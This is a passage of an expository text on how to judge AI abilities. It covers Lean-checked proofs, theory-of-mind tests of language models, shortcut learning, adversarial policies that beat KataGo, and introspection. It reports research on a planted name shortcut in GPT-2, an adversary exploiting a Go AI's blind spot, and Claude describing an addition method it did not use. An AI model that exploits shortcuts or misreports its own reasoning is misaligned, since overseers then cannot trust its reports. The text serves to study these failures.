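However, Impagliazzo told AFP, in an interview that The Standard published, that he would have preferred a human discoverer who could explain the thinking behind the result, because the thinking is often more valuable than the solution. That is a good reason to study how the model found the algorithm, but it doesn't affect whether the algorithm is correct.

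### A conjecture about quantum computers

The Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture concerns polynomials whose inputs are *n* bits and whose values always lie between 0 and 1. The influence of a bit measures how much the value changes when that bit flips:

influence of bit *i* = average of (*p*(*X*) − *p*(*X* with bit *i* flipped))²,

taken over all inputs *X*. For example, let *p* be the average of 100 bits. Flipping one bit changes *p* by 0.01, so every bit has an influence of only 0.0001. But *p* itself hardly varies from one random input to the next, and its variance is just 0.0025. The conjecture says that a polynomial of low degree cannot vary a lot and still have only bits of tiny influence.

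*A proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis conjecture* (Turturean, 2026) gives a proof that some bit always has an influence of at least (*v*/*d*)^7, where *v* is the variance and *d* the degree. Earlier bounds for the general case weakened exponentially as the degree rose, and one announced proof had been withdrawn.

The result matters for quantum computing because the probability that a quantum algorithm answers "yes" after looking up *T* bits of its input is a polynomial of degree at most 2*T*. An ordinary algorithm can look up the most influential bit, fix its value in the polynomial, and repeat until little variation remains. The theorem guarantees that, for most inputs, this works after a number of steps that grows only as a power of *T*. Exponential savings in look-ups therefore require inputs with special structure, such as the repeating pattern used by a well-known quantum factoring algorithm.

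More is public about how this proof was produced. Turturean, who works at the company Physical Superintelligence, chose the problem and built and ran a system in which many copies of a non-public Anthropic model worked together. Some copies searched for existing ideas, proposed new ones, or combined and tested them, while others supervised the work and the communication between copies. *The Quantum Insider* reported that the system produced the proof on the third day of a run. The proof uses elementary methods, and several steps are inspired by earlier work by mathematicians. One copy of a model also wrote the first draft of the paper, which Turturean then edited.

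Lean checked the proof of the main theorem and of the version that matches the original conjecture. A colleague of Turturean's audited it, and four computer scientists at MIT and Stanford worked through it until they could explain it in their own way. Their paper, *Proof of the Aaronson–Ambainis Conjecture* (Blanc, Docter and colleagues, 2026), divides it into four main steps and connects each to existing mathematics. They used Anthropic's public models to help them. *A short proof of the Aaronson-Ambainis Conjecture via the completion framework* (Huffstutler, Miloschewsky and Podder, 2026) gives a shorter proof. It needs only a special case of one of Turturean's inequalities and includes its own proof of that case.

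Mathematicians can therefore understand this proof without understanding the model that found it. The proof explains why the theorem is true, but not how the model found the proof.

### What a checker settles

Lean requires definitions, statements and proofs to be written in a formal language. A small part of the program, called the kernel, checks that each step follows from the axioms and earlier steps by fixed rules. The kernel receives only the written proof, so the result doesn't depend on whether a mathematician, a language model or random typing produced it.

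A proof includes its reasons, so readers can check whether each step is valid, even if the model found it by analogy, by trial and error or through a feature that people have no word for. The doctor with the puzzling patient can't check a diagnosis this way.

People still have to check that the formal statement matches the intended one. NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem* describes another Claude proof, of a conjecture that Leslie Valiant made in 1979 about how hard certain sums of products are to calculate. In its notes on that proof, Anthropic warned that Lean confirms only the statements in its formal files, not that they match everything claimed in the paper. If a definition were slightly wrong, Lean could accept a correct proof of a different theorem. The kernel might also contain a mistake, so Anthropic ran a second, independently written checker. Comparing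 the statements requires human judgement, but it is usually much less work than checking a long proof, and again it doesn't involve the model's internal states.

Lean settles whether a theorem is true, but crediting a model with the ability to prove theorems means claiming that it can do so reliably. Even a list of successful proofs gives no success rate unless someone also reports the failures. An unreliable model can still be useful if a checker tests its proofs. Suppose a model finds a correct proof once in every 1,000 independent attempts. With a checker to discard the failures, 1,000 attempts have a 63 percent chance of yielding at least one proof that anyone can rely on. Without a checker, a person who picks one of the model's answers will be wrong 99.9 percent of the time.

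The ability may therefore belong to a larger system that includes the model. For the Aaronson–Ambainis conjecture, that system included many copies of the model, a program that organised them and a person who chose the problem. We can credit the system with proving a hard conjecture, but we should not assume that one copy, asked once, would do the same. This is Harding and Sharadin's distinction between an ability in general and an ability in a particular setting.

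### Work without a checker

Most work has nothing like Lean to test it. Even the mathematical projects included some work that Lean couldn't test, because a proof it accepts can still be very hard for people to read. GeekWeek reports that before OpenAI published its refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a team of three scientists spent ten days making the proof more readable. Turturean also reviewed a model's draft and took responsibility for its correctness. Lean's approval of a proof is no evidence that a paper explains it well, though the editing doesn't prove that the models' drafts were bad, since people edit one another's papers too.

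A checker can also help during the work, because the model can try again when the checker rejects an attempt. A model asked to explain why a company's sales fell has no such checker. It could stop at the first plausible explanation, and a reader might not notice that a better one existed.

The models that found the proofs may also be good at work such as writing research reports, but nobody can infer that from the proofs. An employer who wants to know whether a model can write a sound research report has to give it reports to write and find people able to judge them. Judging becomes harder as the work goes beyond what those people could have done themselves.

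## Tests of reasoning about other people's beliefs

Psychologists use the term "theory of mind" for the ability to attribute beliefs, wishes and other mental states to people and use them to explain or predict what those people do. No equivalent of the rules of chess or a proof checker settles whether a language model has this ability. Researchers mostly agree about which answers models gave in the tests, but not about whether those answers justify crediting a model with the ability.

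The usual test is the false-belief task. In Heinz Wimmer and Josef Perner's 1983 version, Maxi and his mother put some chocolate in a blue cupboard. While Maxi is at the playground, his mother moves it to a green cupboard. The child being tested has to say where Maxi will look for the chocolate when he comes home. The right answer is the blue cupboard, because Maxi didn't see the chocolate move, but a child who thinks only about where the chocolate is will say the green one. None of the three- to four-year-olds in the study got this right, compared with 57 percent of the four- to six-year-olds and 86 percent of the six- to nine-year-olds.

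### Kosinski's forty tasks

In *Theory of Mind May Have Spontaneously Emerged in Large Language Models*, Kosinski (2023) gave several language models 40 false-belief tasks. The first version of GPT-3 solved about 40 percent, the same as children aged three and a half. A version from January 2022 solved 70 percent, the same as six-year-olds, and GPT-3.5, from November 2022, solved 90 percent.

A model could get such scores by assuming that the character in the story is always wrong. *Evaluating Large Language Models in Theory of Mind Tasks* (Kosinski, 2023), a revised study, therefore included stories in each task in which the character's belief is true. In one task, Sam finds a closed bag of popcorn labelled "chocolate". She has never seen the bag before, and she reads the label without looking inside. The model has to complete two sentences. In one, Sam phones a friend to say what the bag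 she has found is full of. In the other, she opens the bag and sees what is in it, which tests whether the model has followed the story. GPT-4 completed the phone call with "chocolate" in all 1,000 trials.

In the three control stories, Sam looks inside the bag first, the label is correct, or Sam learns the contents from a cousin she believes. She should then tell her friend about popcorn, and GPT-4 gave that answer in 88.5, 99.7 and 99.6 percent of trials, respectively. Kosinski also reversed all four stories by swapping the popcorn and the chocolate. He counted a task as solved only if the model continued both sentences correctly in all eight stories.

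Kosinski tested 11 models this way. Correcting flaws in the stories reduced GPT-3.5's score from 90 to 60 percent, and adding the controls reduced it to 20 percent. GPT-4's score fell only from 95 to 75 percent, which still matched that of six-year-olds. This scoring is stricter than what psychologists normally use with children. If errors were independent, a model would have to answer about 98 percent of questions correctly to solve 75 percent of the tasks, and about 90 percent to solve 20 percent.

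Psychologists accept the tasks Kosinski used as evidence of theory of mind in children, so if a model passes them, either the model has the ability or the tasks don't measure it. Kosinski favoured the first explanation. In an interview reported in PsyPost's *Stanford scientist discovers that AI has developed an uncanny human-like ability* (2025), Kosinski argued that human language reflects reasoning, personality and emotion, so a model that predicts the next word must model those processes too. This argument assumes that accurate prediction requires a model of the underlying cause. The network trained on planetary orbits gives reason to doubt that assumption, because it predicted the planets' positions accurately without learning a usable law of gravitation.

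### Ullman's altered stories

Ullman (2023), in *Large Language Models Fail on Trivial Alterations to Theory-of-Mind Tasks*, gave GPT-3.5 slightly altered versions of two of Kosinski's original stories. One was the story of the bag. In the other, John puts a cat in a basket and leaves, and Mark moves the cat to a box before John returns. The table gives the probability of the wrong answer when the model completed a sentence about what the character believes or thinks.

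| Change to the story | Wrong answer | Probability (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| The bag is transparent | chocolate | 95 |
| Sam cannot read | chocolate | 98 |
| A friend whom Sam believes has told her that the bag contains popcorn | chocolate | 97 |
| Sam filled the bag and wrote the label herself | chocolate | 87 |
| The cat's containers are transparent | first container | 94 |
| The cat sits on the containers, in plain view | basket | 97 |
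| Mark phones John to say that he is going to move the cat | basket | 97 |
| The question is about Mark, who moved the cat | basket | 99 |

Ullman argued that such failures should outweigh a good average. If a machine gets 100 easy multiplications right but fails completely on 213 × 261, we conclude that it hasn't learned to multiply, not that it scores 99 percent. Kosinski replied that eight stories based on two of the 40 tasks cannot show how often a model fails, and that a model might fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand transparency. Both points are fair, but Kosinski's own controls later confirmed that GPT-3.5's success depended heavily on the form of the stories.

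The model's answers also changed with the wording, which makes individual failures hard to interpret. When the sentence to complete was about what Sam loves eating, instead of what she believes is in the transparent bag, the model preferred the right answer, "popcorn", by 58 to 36 percent. Ullman had first reported a wrong answer here too, but traced it to an accidental extra space in the prompt. The story about Mark is itself ambiguous, because it mentions that John and Mark don't know what happened while they were away, which a reader could take as a hint that somebody moved the cat again.

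Ullman expected later models to answer questions about such stories correctly, and argued that we could escape Kosinski's dilemma even then. A test can be valid for children but not for language models, because we know other things about children, including that they learn from far less language. Ullman cited Block's argument that the process behind an answer matters as well as the answer. Decades of research also link children's scores on these tests to their social abilities in daily life. Without similar research on models, a model's score is weaker evidence than a child's.

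Ullman also recommended starting from a strong presumption that models lack theory of mind, because people readily see minds where there are none. This is sensible for a scientist trying to explain how a model works, but less suitable for a developer worried that a model could manipulate its users, since a model that only behaves as if it tracks their beliefs might do just as much harm.

### Models and schoolchildren

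Most early studies compared models with scores from older research on children. In *Theory of Mind in Large Language Models*, van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues (2023) instead gave 11 models and 73 children aged seven to ten the same kinds of test. These included simple false-belief stories, stories about what one character thinks another believes, stories about white lies, sarcasm and bluffing, and questions with up to five levels of belief about belief. The researchers also rewrote the published stories, sometimes changing only names and objects and sometimes inventing a new situation.

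GPT-4 scored above the children overall. It was nearly perfect on the stories about white lies and sarcasm, and rewriting those stories made almost no difference to the larger models' scores. But on entirely new stories about what one character believes another believes, both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 scored well below the children. The children's scores were easy to beat. The seven- and eight-year-olds averaged only 0.45 out of 1 on the simple false-belief stories, partly because they had to read the stories on a screen, type their answers and explain them.

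None of the four base models reached the children's overall level. A base model is trained only to continue text, not to follow instructions, so the form of the test may partly explain this result. The form of the question mattered for other models too. A version of GPT-3 did well when Kosinski asked it to complete sentences but badly when van Duijn, van Dijk and colleagues asked it open questions.

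A base model may respond to a question by writing more questions, even if it assigns a higher probability to the right answer than to the wrong one. Kouwenhoven, van der Meer and van Duijn (2026), in *Traces of Social Competence in Large Language Models*, avoided this difficulty by measuring the probabilities directly. They gave the model a story and an unfinished sentence, then compared the probabilities it assigned to the two locations that could complete the sentence.

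### What newer models get wrong

These 2023 results come from models that companies have long since replaced. Kouwenhoven and colleagues tested 17 newer models with publicly available weights, from families including Llama 3 and OLMo 3. They used 12 stories in 16 versions each, and the character saw the object move in only half of the versions. They also searched the OLMo models' training data and confirmed that it did not include the stories.

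Larger models did better when the character's belief was false, but worse when it was true. The wording of the unfinished sentence explains much of this. "She thinks the book is in the" helped models when the belief was false and hurt them when it was true, while "She goes to get the book from the" had the opposite effect. Kouwenhoven and colleagues suggest that models have learned how people ordinarily use the word "thinks". A speaker who knows that Bo went to the store would normally say "Alex knows that Bo went", so "Alex thinks that Bo went" implies that he may not have gone. The word may therefore make a model more likely to name whichever location the object is not in.

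They followed OLMo 2 through its training and found that this pattern arose while the model was learning to predict text. Later training in following instructions weakened it, but training in step-by-step reasoning strengthened it. They also isolated a direction in the activations that corresponds to "think", and pushing the activations along it showed that it helps cause the pattern. People show a milder form of the same effect. Kouwenhoven and colleagues report that *Language Statistics and False Belief Reasoning* (2026), which tested 41 models with public weights, found that verbs like "think" affect people's answers in similar ways.

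So a high score on false-belief stories alone is poor evidence that a model tracks beliefs, even if the model is recent. But the errors don't show that the models ignore beliefs. A model could correctly infer that the character saw the book move and still give the wrong answer because the word "thinks" affects its answer more than that inference does.

The strongest models of 2026 do better than these, though not reliably. In their textbook, van Duijn and colleagues conclude that frontier models match people on many tests of theory of mind but still make mistakes when testers make simple changes to the format. Even when models correctly predict what someone believes, they don't always act accordingly. *Doing Things with Words* (2025) found that GPT-4o-mini was consistently poor at choosing suitable actions in simulated social situations, but that is a small, older model. As Ullman foresaw,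 success on his eight stories would prove little today, because they have been public since 2023 and companies could have trained their models on them.

### Matching people's answers or their reasoning

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models*, trace much of the disagreement to two meanings of "having" theory of mind. On the behaviour-matching definition, a model has theory of mind if it infers the same mental states as people do from the same observed actions. On the computation-matching definition, it must also infer them by the same mental procedure that people use.

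This explains how studies could reach opposite conclusions without contradicting each other. Those in favour of crediting the models mostly reported that the models gave the same answers as people, while those against mostly used altered stories to argue that the models reached their answers differently from people. Hu and colleagues prefer the computation-matching definition. They imagine an engineer who hears that animals show self-recognition by touching a red dot on their foreheads when they see it in a mirror. The engineer programs a robot to raise its arm to its forehead whenever it sees a red dot. The robot passes the test, but nobody should conclude that it recognises itself or that the test is useless for animals.

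If theory of mind means matching human behaviour, researchers can credit a model with it without knowing the model's mechanism. They need to compare the model's answers with people's answers on a wide range of new stories. Oddly, though, a model that answered all of the false-belief questions in Kouwenhoven and colleagues' set correctly would not match people, who answered only 83 percent correctly in an earlier study. Anyone who mainly wants a model to predict what people will do should instead define the ability as making those predictions correctly, which doesn't require knowing the mechanism first either.

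If theory of mind means matching the human computation, a test score alone is not enough, because a different procedure could produce the same answers. Behaviour can still provide indirect evidence. Hu and colleagues recommend tests that keep the principle but change the situation. For example, a model might learn from scenes in which someone saves effort by crossing a bridge instead of walking around a pit, and then be tested on a scene with a hole in a wall. But full credit would require comparing an account of the model's procedure with an account of the human one.

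Psychologists disagree about how people work out what others believe. Some think that we apply a theory of how beliefs and desires lead to action, others that we imagine ourselves in the other person's place, and others that we do both. Taken strictly, the definition that requires a model to use the human method therefore makes it impossible for now to credit any model with theory of mind, however well it predicts people. It also excludes a model that tracks beliefs accurately by a method people don't use. Millière and Rathkopf would consider that exclusion anthropocentric bias.

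### Beliefs in the activations

A few researchers have looked for representations of characters' beliefs inside language models. As van Duijn and colleagues describe, Zhu and colleagues (2024) gave false-belief stories to two small models, Mistral-7B and DeepSeek-7B, and trained linear probes on their activations. The probes could decode the character's belief separately from the actual state of the world. Shifting the activations along the probes' directions changed the models' performance on belief tasks, including kinds of task that the probes had not been trained on. Bortoletto and colleagues (2024) found that models represent the actual situation fairly stably, but that irrelevant changes to the prompt disturb their representation of someone else's belief. The weakness that Ullman found in models' answers therefore exists in their internal representations too.

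Prakash, Shapira and colleagues (2025), in *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs*, traced how Llama-3-70B-Instruct gets from a story to an answer about a character's belief, which these studies don't explain. They reported similar results for two other models. They wrote simple stories in which two people each fill a container. In one, Bob fills a bottle with beer, then Carla fills a cup with coffee. The model has to say what one of them believes a container holds, and to answer "unknown" if that person could not have seen it filled.

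Prakash and colleagues proposed that the model labels each person, container and drink by its order in the story. At the word "coffee", it stores the labels for "second person", "second container" and "second drink" together. A question about Carla and the cup contains the labels "second person" and "second container", which the model uses to find the matching entry and get "second drink". It then uses that label to fetch the word "coffee". Prakash and colleagues call each of these steps a lookback.

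They tested this by copying activations between stories. In another story, Carla fills the cup with tea before Bob fills the bottle, so the answer to the same question is "tea", the first drink. They copied the activations at the last position of this story's prompt into the model's run on the original story. When they copied them after layer 56, the model answered "tea" in all 80 cases. When they copied them at layers 34 to 52, it answered "beer". That answer is wrong for both stories, but the proposal predicts it. At those layers the activations carry the label "first drink", and the first drink in the original story is beer. Associations between words alone would not explain this answer.

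Another lookback handles what characters can see. If the story adds that Bob can observe Carla's actions, the correct answer is that he believes the cup contains coffee. Prakash and colleagues copied the activations for the added sentence, at layers 10 to 23, into a run on a story in which Bob could not see Carla. The model's answer changed from "unknown" to the drink.

This is good evidence that the models solved these stories by a systematic method. It is less clear that the method deserves the name "theory of mind". The models could use the same lookbacks to answer "What did Carla put in the cup?", which isn't about beliefs, and Prakash and colleagues think the mechanism serves many kinds of reasoning. In the basic stories, people don't know about things they didn't see, but nobody moves anything without their knowledge, the way Maxi's mother does. Prakash and colleagues did find the mechanism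 in a separate set of more varied stories. But their main experiments used only stories the model had answered correctly, so they explain its correct answers better than its mistakes.

### Has anyone changed their mind?

Kosinski and Ullman have moved closer together, mainly because of behavioural evidence. After criticism from Ullman and others, Kosinski added the true-belief controls and reported lower scores. In the revised paper, he says that his conclusions are unchanged but leaves readers to decide whether current models have theory of mind. In the 2025 paper with Hu and Sosa, Ullman accepted that a model might fail the transparent-bag story because it doesn't understand transparency, as Kosinski had argued in reply. By then, Strachan and colleagues had found that people also do worse on such altered stories, though not as badly as models.

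Mechanistic work seems to have had less influence. Natalie Shapira led a study that attributed models' apparent theory of mind to shallow heuristics, and she also co-wrote the lookback paper, which reports strong evidence of a systematic solution. Her work is the closest example of a change of position, but the two studies used different models and stories, so both findings can be correct. Hu and colleagues welcome research on mechanisms but warn that it cannot replace a definition, because researchers must first decide what counts as representing a belief.

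Examining a model's activations while it gets an altered story wrong could show why it fails. If the activations represented Sam as believing that the transparent bag contains popcorn, and the word "believes" then pushed the answer towards "chocolate", the model would have tracked her belief but failed to use it. That would support the claim that the failure hides a competence. If the activations already represented her as believing that the bag contains chocolate, the model would have failed to track her belief, which would support Ullman.

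Van Duijn and colleagues propose an experiment closer to real use. A model would play a cooperative card game such as Hanabi, in which players must work out what their partners know, without being asked about beliefs. During play, researchers would change the model's representation of a partner's belief and see whether its moves changed accordingly. Nobody had run this experiment when they proposed it. If the moves changed as expected across many games and situations, that would be strong evidence that the model uses beliefs to decide what to do, and not only to answer questions about stories. Under the computation-matching definition, even this result would not establish the ability until psychologists settle how people reason about beliefs.

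## Abilities credited and then cut back

Researchers still disagree about whether language models have theory of mind. There is less disagreement about some other abilities, because later work showed that a system had passed its tests for the wrong reason, or that its ability was narrower than its scores suggested.

### COVID-19 in chest X-rays

In 2020 several research groups reported that neural networks could detect COVID-19 in chest X-rays with high accuracy. DeGrave, Janizek and Lee (2020), in *AI for radiographic COVID-19 detection selects shortcuts over signal*, noticed that the groups had taken training X-rays of infected patients from one source and those of other patients from another. Any consistent difference between the sources, even in the lettering on the images, would therefore separate infected patients from the others perfectly.

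Developers of networks that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays usually published instructions for building them, not the trained networks. According to Physics World's *Machine-learning models that detect COVID-19 on chest X-rays are not suitable*, DeGrave and colleagues therefore built and audited hundreds of networks of the same kind, using two training sets. One combined 408 positive images, collected from scientific papers and websites, with 112,120 negative images from a single American hospital. The other took both positive and negative images from the Valencia region of Spain. The researchers tested the networks on new images from the sources used in training, then on images from the other set.

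DeGrave and colleagues measured accuracy as the probability that a network scores a randomly chosen positive image higher than a randomly chosen negative one, so guessing would give 0.5. The networks reached 0.99 on images from the same sources as their training images. On images from other hospitals, they reached 0.70 or 0.76, depending on the training set. At best, they kept about half of their advantage over guessing.

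This test exposed the error but not its cause, so the researchers used saliency maps, which estimate how much each pixel contributes to a network's output. The maps sometimes highlighted the lungs. They also highlighted the letters that mark the left or right side of the body, arrows added to the image, the image's edges and corners, the diaphragm and the outline of the heart. Radiologists do not routinely use any of these to look for COVID-19.

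The researchers then tested this by editing some images. When they swapped the side markers of a positive and a negative image, the network's estimated probability that the negative image showed COVID-19 rose from about one in a million to about 50 percent. The estimate for the positive image stayed near 99 percent, so the marker was not the only cue. In another negative image, they moved the patient's shoulders to the top corners, where they tended to appear in positive images. This increased the odds of a positive result several hundredfold.

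The networks may still have had some real ability. When DeGrave and colleagues trained another network to make negative images look positive, it changed the markers and also made the lungs cloudier, so the images contain medical signs that a network can learn. But they concluded that only a minority of the networks' performance came from such signs. *A Pipeline for Automated Quality Control of Chest Radiographs* cites a review from a year into the pandemic that found a lack of models fit for clinical use, and names shortcuts as a major reason.

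Some networks' scores fell less on images from other sites. *An automated COVID-19 triage pipeline using artificial intelligence based on chest radiographs* describes one that scored 0.925 on images from its own source and 0.839 and 0.798 on images from elsewhere. It also flagged 17 of 38 X-rays that came from infected patients but had originally been reported as normal. None of the study's seven radiologists caught more than two of these. The network may have found a real sign that radiologists don't know, or it may have used a shortcut. This uncertainty is an example of Boge's Actually Smart Hans Problem. The smaller drop at other sites favours the first explanation but doesn't prove it.

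### Actors' names in film reviews

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2025), in *Short-circuiting Shortcuts*, planted a shortcut to study how a network uses it. They trained GPT-2 to classify nearly 25,000 excerpts from film reviews as positive or negative. In about 0.3 percent of the excerpts, they inserted the name of a "good" actor, who appeared only in positive reviews, or a "bad" actor, who appeared only in negative ones. They then tested the network on new reviews with different names inserted. The table gives the percentage it classified correctly.

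| Review | Original name | Good actor's name | Bad actor's name |
|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 84 | 97 | 54 |
| Negative | 70 | 33 | 87 |

Swapping in a misleading name reduced accuracy by 33 points on average, so it must have changed the network's verdict on at least a third of the reviews. After training with the names added to 1 percent of the reviews, the network misclassified every review that contained a misleading name.

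Before looking inside the network, Eshuijs and colleagues had planted a shortcut and confirmed by swapping names that the network relied on it. Queloz and Beckmann reverse this order when they present this as a case of mechanistic analysis revealing that a reliable classifier used a shortcut.

They used activation patching to find the attention heads responsible. In positive reviews containing the bad actor's name, they replaced one component's activation at a time with its activation from a run with a neutral name. One head in a late layer had by far the largest effect on the verdict, and two others had smaller effects. They then repeated the procedure one step further back and traced the effect to the first layer's units, which seem to retrieve information about the name. The heads carry that information to the position where the network produces its verdict, and push the verdict towards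 "negative" regardless of the rest of the review.

When Eshuijs and colleagues switched off the heads that pushed hardest towards a verdict, the average loss from a misleading name fell from 30 points to 6. With the original names, the network still classified 82 percent of positive reviews and 73 percent of negative ones correctly. It therefore had a modest ability to judge reviews, which the shortcut had been overriding. Examining the network's internals allowed the researchers to remove most of the shortcut's effect without retraining, although it was not what exposed the shortcut.

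### Beating a superhuman Go program

By 2022 the best Go programs were far stronger than any human player. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained an adversary, a program whose only purpose was to beat KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. The adversary learned from the results of repeated games against a fixed copy of KataGo. It had access to the KataGo network's evaluation of any position, but not to the network's weights or activations.

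Human amateurs could beat the adversary, but it won 97.3 percent of 1,000 games against a version of KataGo that examined 4,096 positions before each move, which is enough search to beat the best human players. It still won 72 percent of 50 games when KataGo examined ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on a powerful home computer.

In Go, a player captures a group of connected stones by filling every empty point next to it. The adversary won by leading KataGo into one kind of position, in which KataGo formed a large ring of stones that the adversary then surrounded and captured. KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99 percent for most of the game, and often detected the danger only one move before the capture.

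One of the researchers, an expert Go player, learned the method from the adversary's games and used it without a computer's help to win more than 90 percent of games against a top-ranked KataGo program on a public server. This player also won after giving the program a nine-stone head start, with which a human professional would almost never lose. Other players have since beaten several leading programs in the same way.

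Wang and colleagues examined KataGo's activations only after they had found the weakness. They compared a position containing a ring with one in which changing a single stone had broken the ring. The activations differed sharply in a few places in layer 26, which suggests where the error arises but not why.

In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues tested three defences and trained a new adversary against each defended program, which examined 65,536 positions before each move.

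| Defence | Games won by the new adversary (percent) |
|---|---|
| KataGo's developer added positions with rings to its training | 56 |
| Researchers alternately trained the program and its adversary for nine rounds | 42 |
| Researchers built a program with another type of network, a vision transformer | 78 |

The first two defences worked well against the adversaries used in training, but failed against new ones that used slightly different rings. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on KataGo that didn't use a ring. The third defence replaced the usual type of network with a vision transformer. KataGo's developer had suggested that the usual type judges whether a group is safe by a local method that fails on large groups. The vision transformer has a different structure but had the same weakness, so the type of network is unlikely to be the cause.

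KataGo can still beat the strongest human players in ordinary play. These results refute the broader claim that no human can beat it. A careful statement of its ability has to include the kind of opponent, much as one about the taxi networks has to include whether the taxi may face detours.

### Correct definitions and wrong examples

Language models often take exams designed for people. Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), in *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, set out what has to be true for such an exam to be a fair test. Let *f*\*(*x*) be 1 if *x* is a correct use of a concept and 0 if it isn't, and let *f* be the way a particular person or model interprets the concept. A set of questions *S* is a "keystone" if, for every *f* that a human being might hold,

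*f* = *f*\* on all of *S* implies *f* = *f*\* everywhere.

Someone who thinks that the lines of a haiku have five, eight and five syllables will define the form wrongly and make the same mistake in every haiku they write. Because people's misunderstandings follow such patterns, a few questions are enough to detect them. If models can misunderstand a concept in ways that people never do, a model could answer all of those questions correctly and still be wrong elsewhere. Mancoridis and colleagues call this potemkin understanding, after the fake villages that Grigory Potemkin is said to have built.

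"Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models" reports tests of seven models on 32 concepts from literary technique, game theory and the psychology of bias. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2 percent of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed 40 percent of the time when asked to produce an example of it, and just as often when asked to edit one. When they were then asked whether a given example fitted the concept, they were wrong a little over 27 percent of the time, where guessing would be wrong half the time. (The paper reports this last figure as 0.55, on a scale where guessing scores 1.) The poem in which GPT-4o explained the ABAB scheme and then rhymed "out" with "soft" comes from this study.

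The study had no human comparison group, so it is hard to say how unusual these failures are. Mancoridis and colleagues give examples of mistakes that nobody who understood the concept would make, and the rhyme example is convincing. But some questions were about whether a Reddit post showed a certain psychological bias, and well-informed people might also disagree with the experts about that.

Queloz and Beckmann reply that "potemkin" is the wrong word, because there is something behind the facade. GPT-4o could explain the rhyme scheme and tell that its own words did not rhyme, but it lacked the ability to write the poem, or at least did not use that ability. They mention models that failed to balance parentheses because unreliable mechanisms outweighed reliable ones. Strengthening the reliable ones raised accuracy from about zero to nearly 100 percent.

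The reply fits some models better than others. In another test, each model produced an example or a non-example of a concept and later judged whether it fitted the concept. GPT-4o contradicted itself in 32 percent of cases, as one would expect if writing and judging were separate abilities. DeepSeek-R1 contradicted itself in only 2 percent, yet it failed 39 percent of the time when asked to produce examples in the earlier test. The two tests used different prompts, but together they suggest that DeepSeek-R1 often accepted its own mistakes, in which case its judgement was wrong too. On either interpretation, a correct definition justified crediting these models with little more than the ability to define a concept.

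Companies have since replaced all seven models, so these failure rates are no guide to models in use at the end of 2026. The questions are also public, and newer models may have been trained on them, so a fair test would need new concepts or examples.

### How the errors came to light

In all four cases, behavioural tests exposed the error before anyone had explained it. The tests used X-rays from other hospitals, swapped names, an opponent trained to win, and requests to apply a concept instead of defining it. Interpretability is therefore not the only way to catch shortcuts. Researchers can even find a shortcut in the data without testing any diagnostic model. *Training certified detectives to track down the intrinsic shortcuts* describes networks that each check a set of X-rays for one kind of shortcut. The networks showed that image sharpness and contrast separated infected from uninfected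 patients in COVIDx, a public collection assembled by computer scientists. They detected no such shortcuts in three collections curated by medical professionals.

But these cases make behavioural testing look better than it is. If a model that relies on a shortcut passes every behavioural test, people can discover the shortcut only by looking inside the model, and they have little reason to look. DeGrave and colleagues found that patients' positions differed between infected and uninfected patients in both of their X-ray datasets, so a network could use position as a shortcut and still do well on images from the other hospitals. They tried moving a patient's shoulders because the saliency maps had highlighted that region, and a tester with only the scores would have had little reason to think of it.

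Wider testing also needs known correct answers. The rules of Go determine who won, so a computer can search for weaknesses by playing an enormous number of games without human help. A computer cannot search for misdiagnosed X-rays this way, because each new image must come from a patient whose diagnosis is already known. Enthusiasts and professionals had been using KataGo since 2019 and, as far as Wang and colleagues knew, none of them had exploited its weakness, but a directed search found it. Further searches defeated each defence. A failed search is evidence only about attackers with similar methods and computing power.

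Explanation methods can also mislead. In *Impact of Lung Segmentation on the Diagnosis and Explanation of COVID-19*, Bassi and Attux describe their network, whose heat maps highlighted the lung areas that radiologists consider important. But they also found signs of bias from how the image collections were put together. A doctor who saw only the heat maps would have trusted the network too much.

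Different methods of scoring the importance of words in a text often disagree about the same verdict. Eshuijs and colleagues also warn about their own method of tracing a verdict back to particular words. A network that has processed a whole review properly may store its conclusion at the final full stop, and the method would then score the full stop as most important. Researchers can catch some of these errors by changing what an explanation highlights and checking whether the output changes, as DeGrave and colleagues did when they swapped the markers.

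## Introspection

A model's account of its own workings is harder to check than a medical diagnosis, which a tester can compare with what was actually wrong with the patient. Asked how it had added 36 and 59, Claude 3.5 Haiku described the method taught in schools, which involves carrying the 1. Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues found in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) that it had actually used two parallel paths, one for the sum's rough size and one for its last digit. Nobody could have caught the mistake from the conversation alone, because 95 was the right answer and most people would have used the method the model described.

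Queloz and Beckmann compare a language model to a jury with a fresh panel each morning, which relies on notes left by earlier panels. If someone asked the last panel how the jury had reached its verdict, it might describe how juries usually reach one. Similarly, the parts of Claude that explain addition may have no record of how other parts did the sum.

If Claude really had carried the 1, its explanation would have been true, but the model could have learned that explanation from textbooks rather than through introspection. Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, gives the example of a model that correctly describes itself as a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, because it was trained to. A different type of network with the same training would give the same description and be wrong.

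Lindsey counts a model's report of its internal state as introspection only if the state caused the report, so that a different state would have led to a different report. The model must also not have worked out its state by reading its own earlier output, and it must register the state before putting it into words. A model may fail the last condition if researchers push its activations towards the word "love" and ask what it is thinking about. It may begin "I am thinking about" and then say "love" only because that has become the most likely next word.

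### Why questions alone are not enough

A tester who can only ask a model questions cannot check whether the model's internal state caused its report about that state. A new question changes both the internal state and the input text, so a report that seems to track the state may only be tracking the text.

Ji-An and colleagues trained a classifier to tell from Llama-3.1-8B's activations whether the action described in a short sentence was morally wrong. They then labelled sentences with the classifier's output, showed the model some labelled examples, and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, but Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) argue in *Can LLMs Introspect?* that it could have done so without observing its own activations, because the labels mostly depended on whether the action was wrong, which the model could judge from the sentence. They shuffled the moral labels before training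 the classifier, so that it picked out an arbitrary direction in the activations. The new labels still described the model's internal state, but the model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have scored by always giving the more common label.

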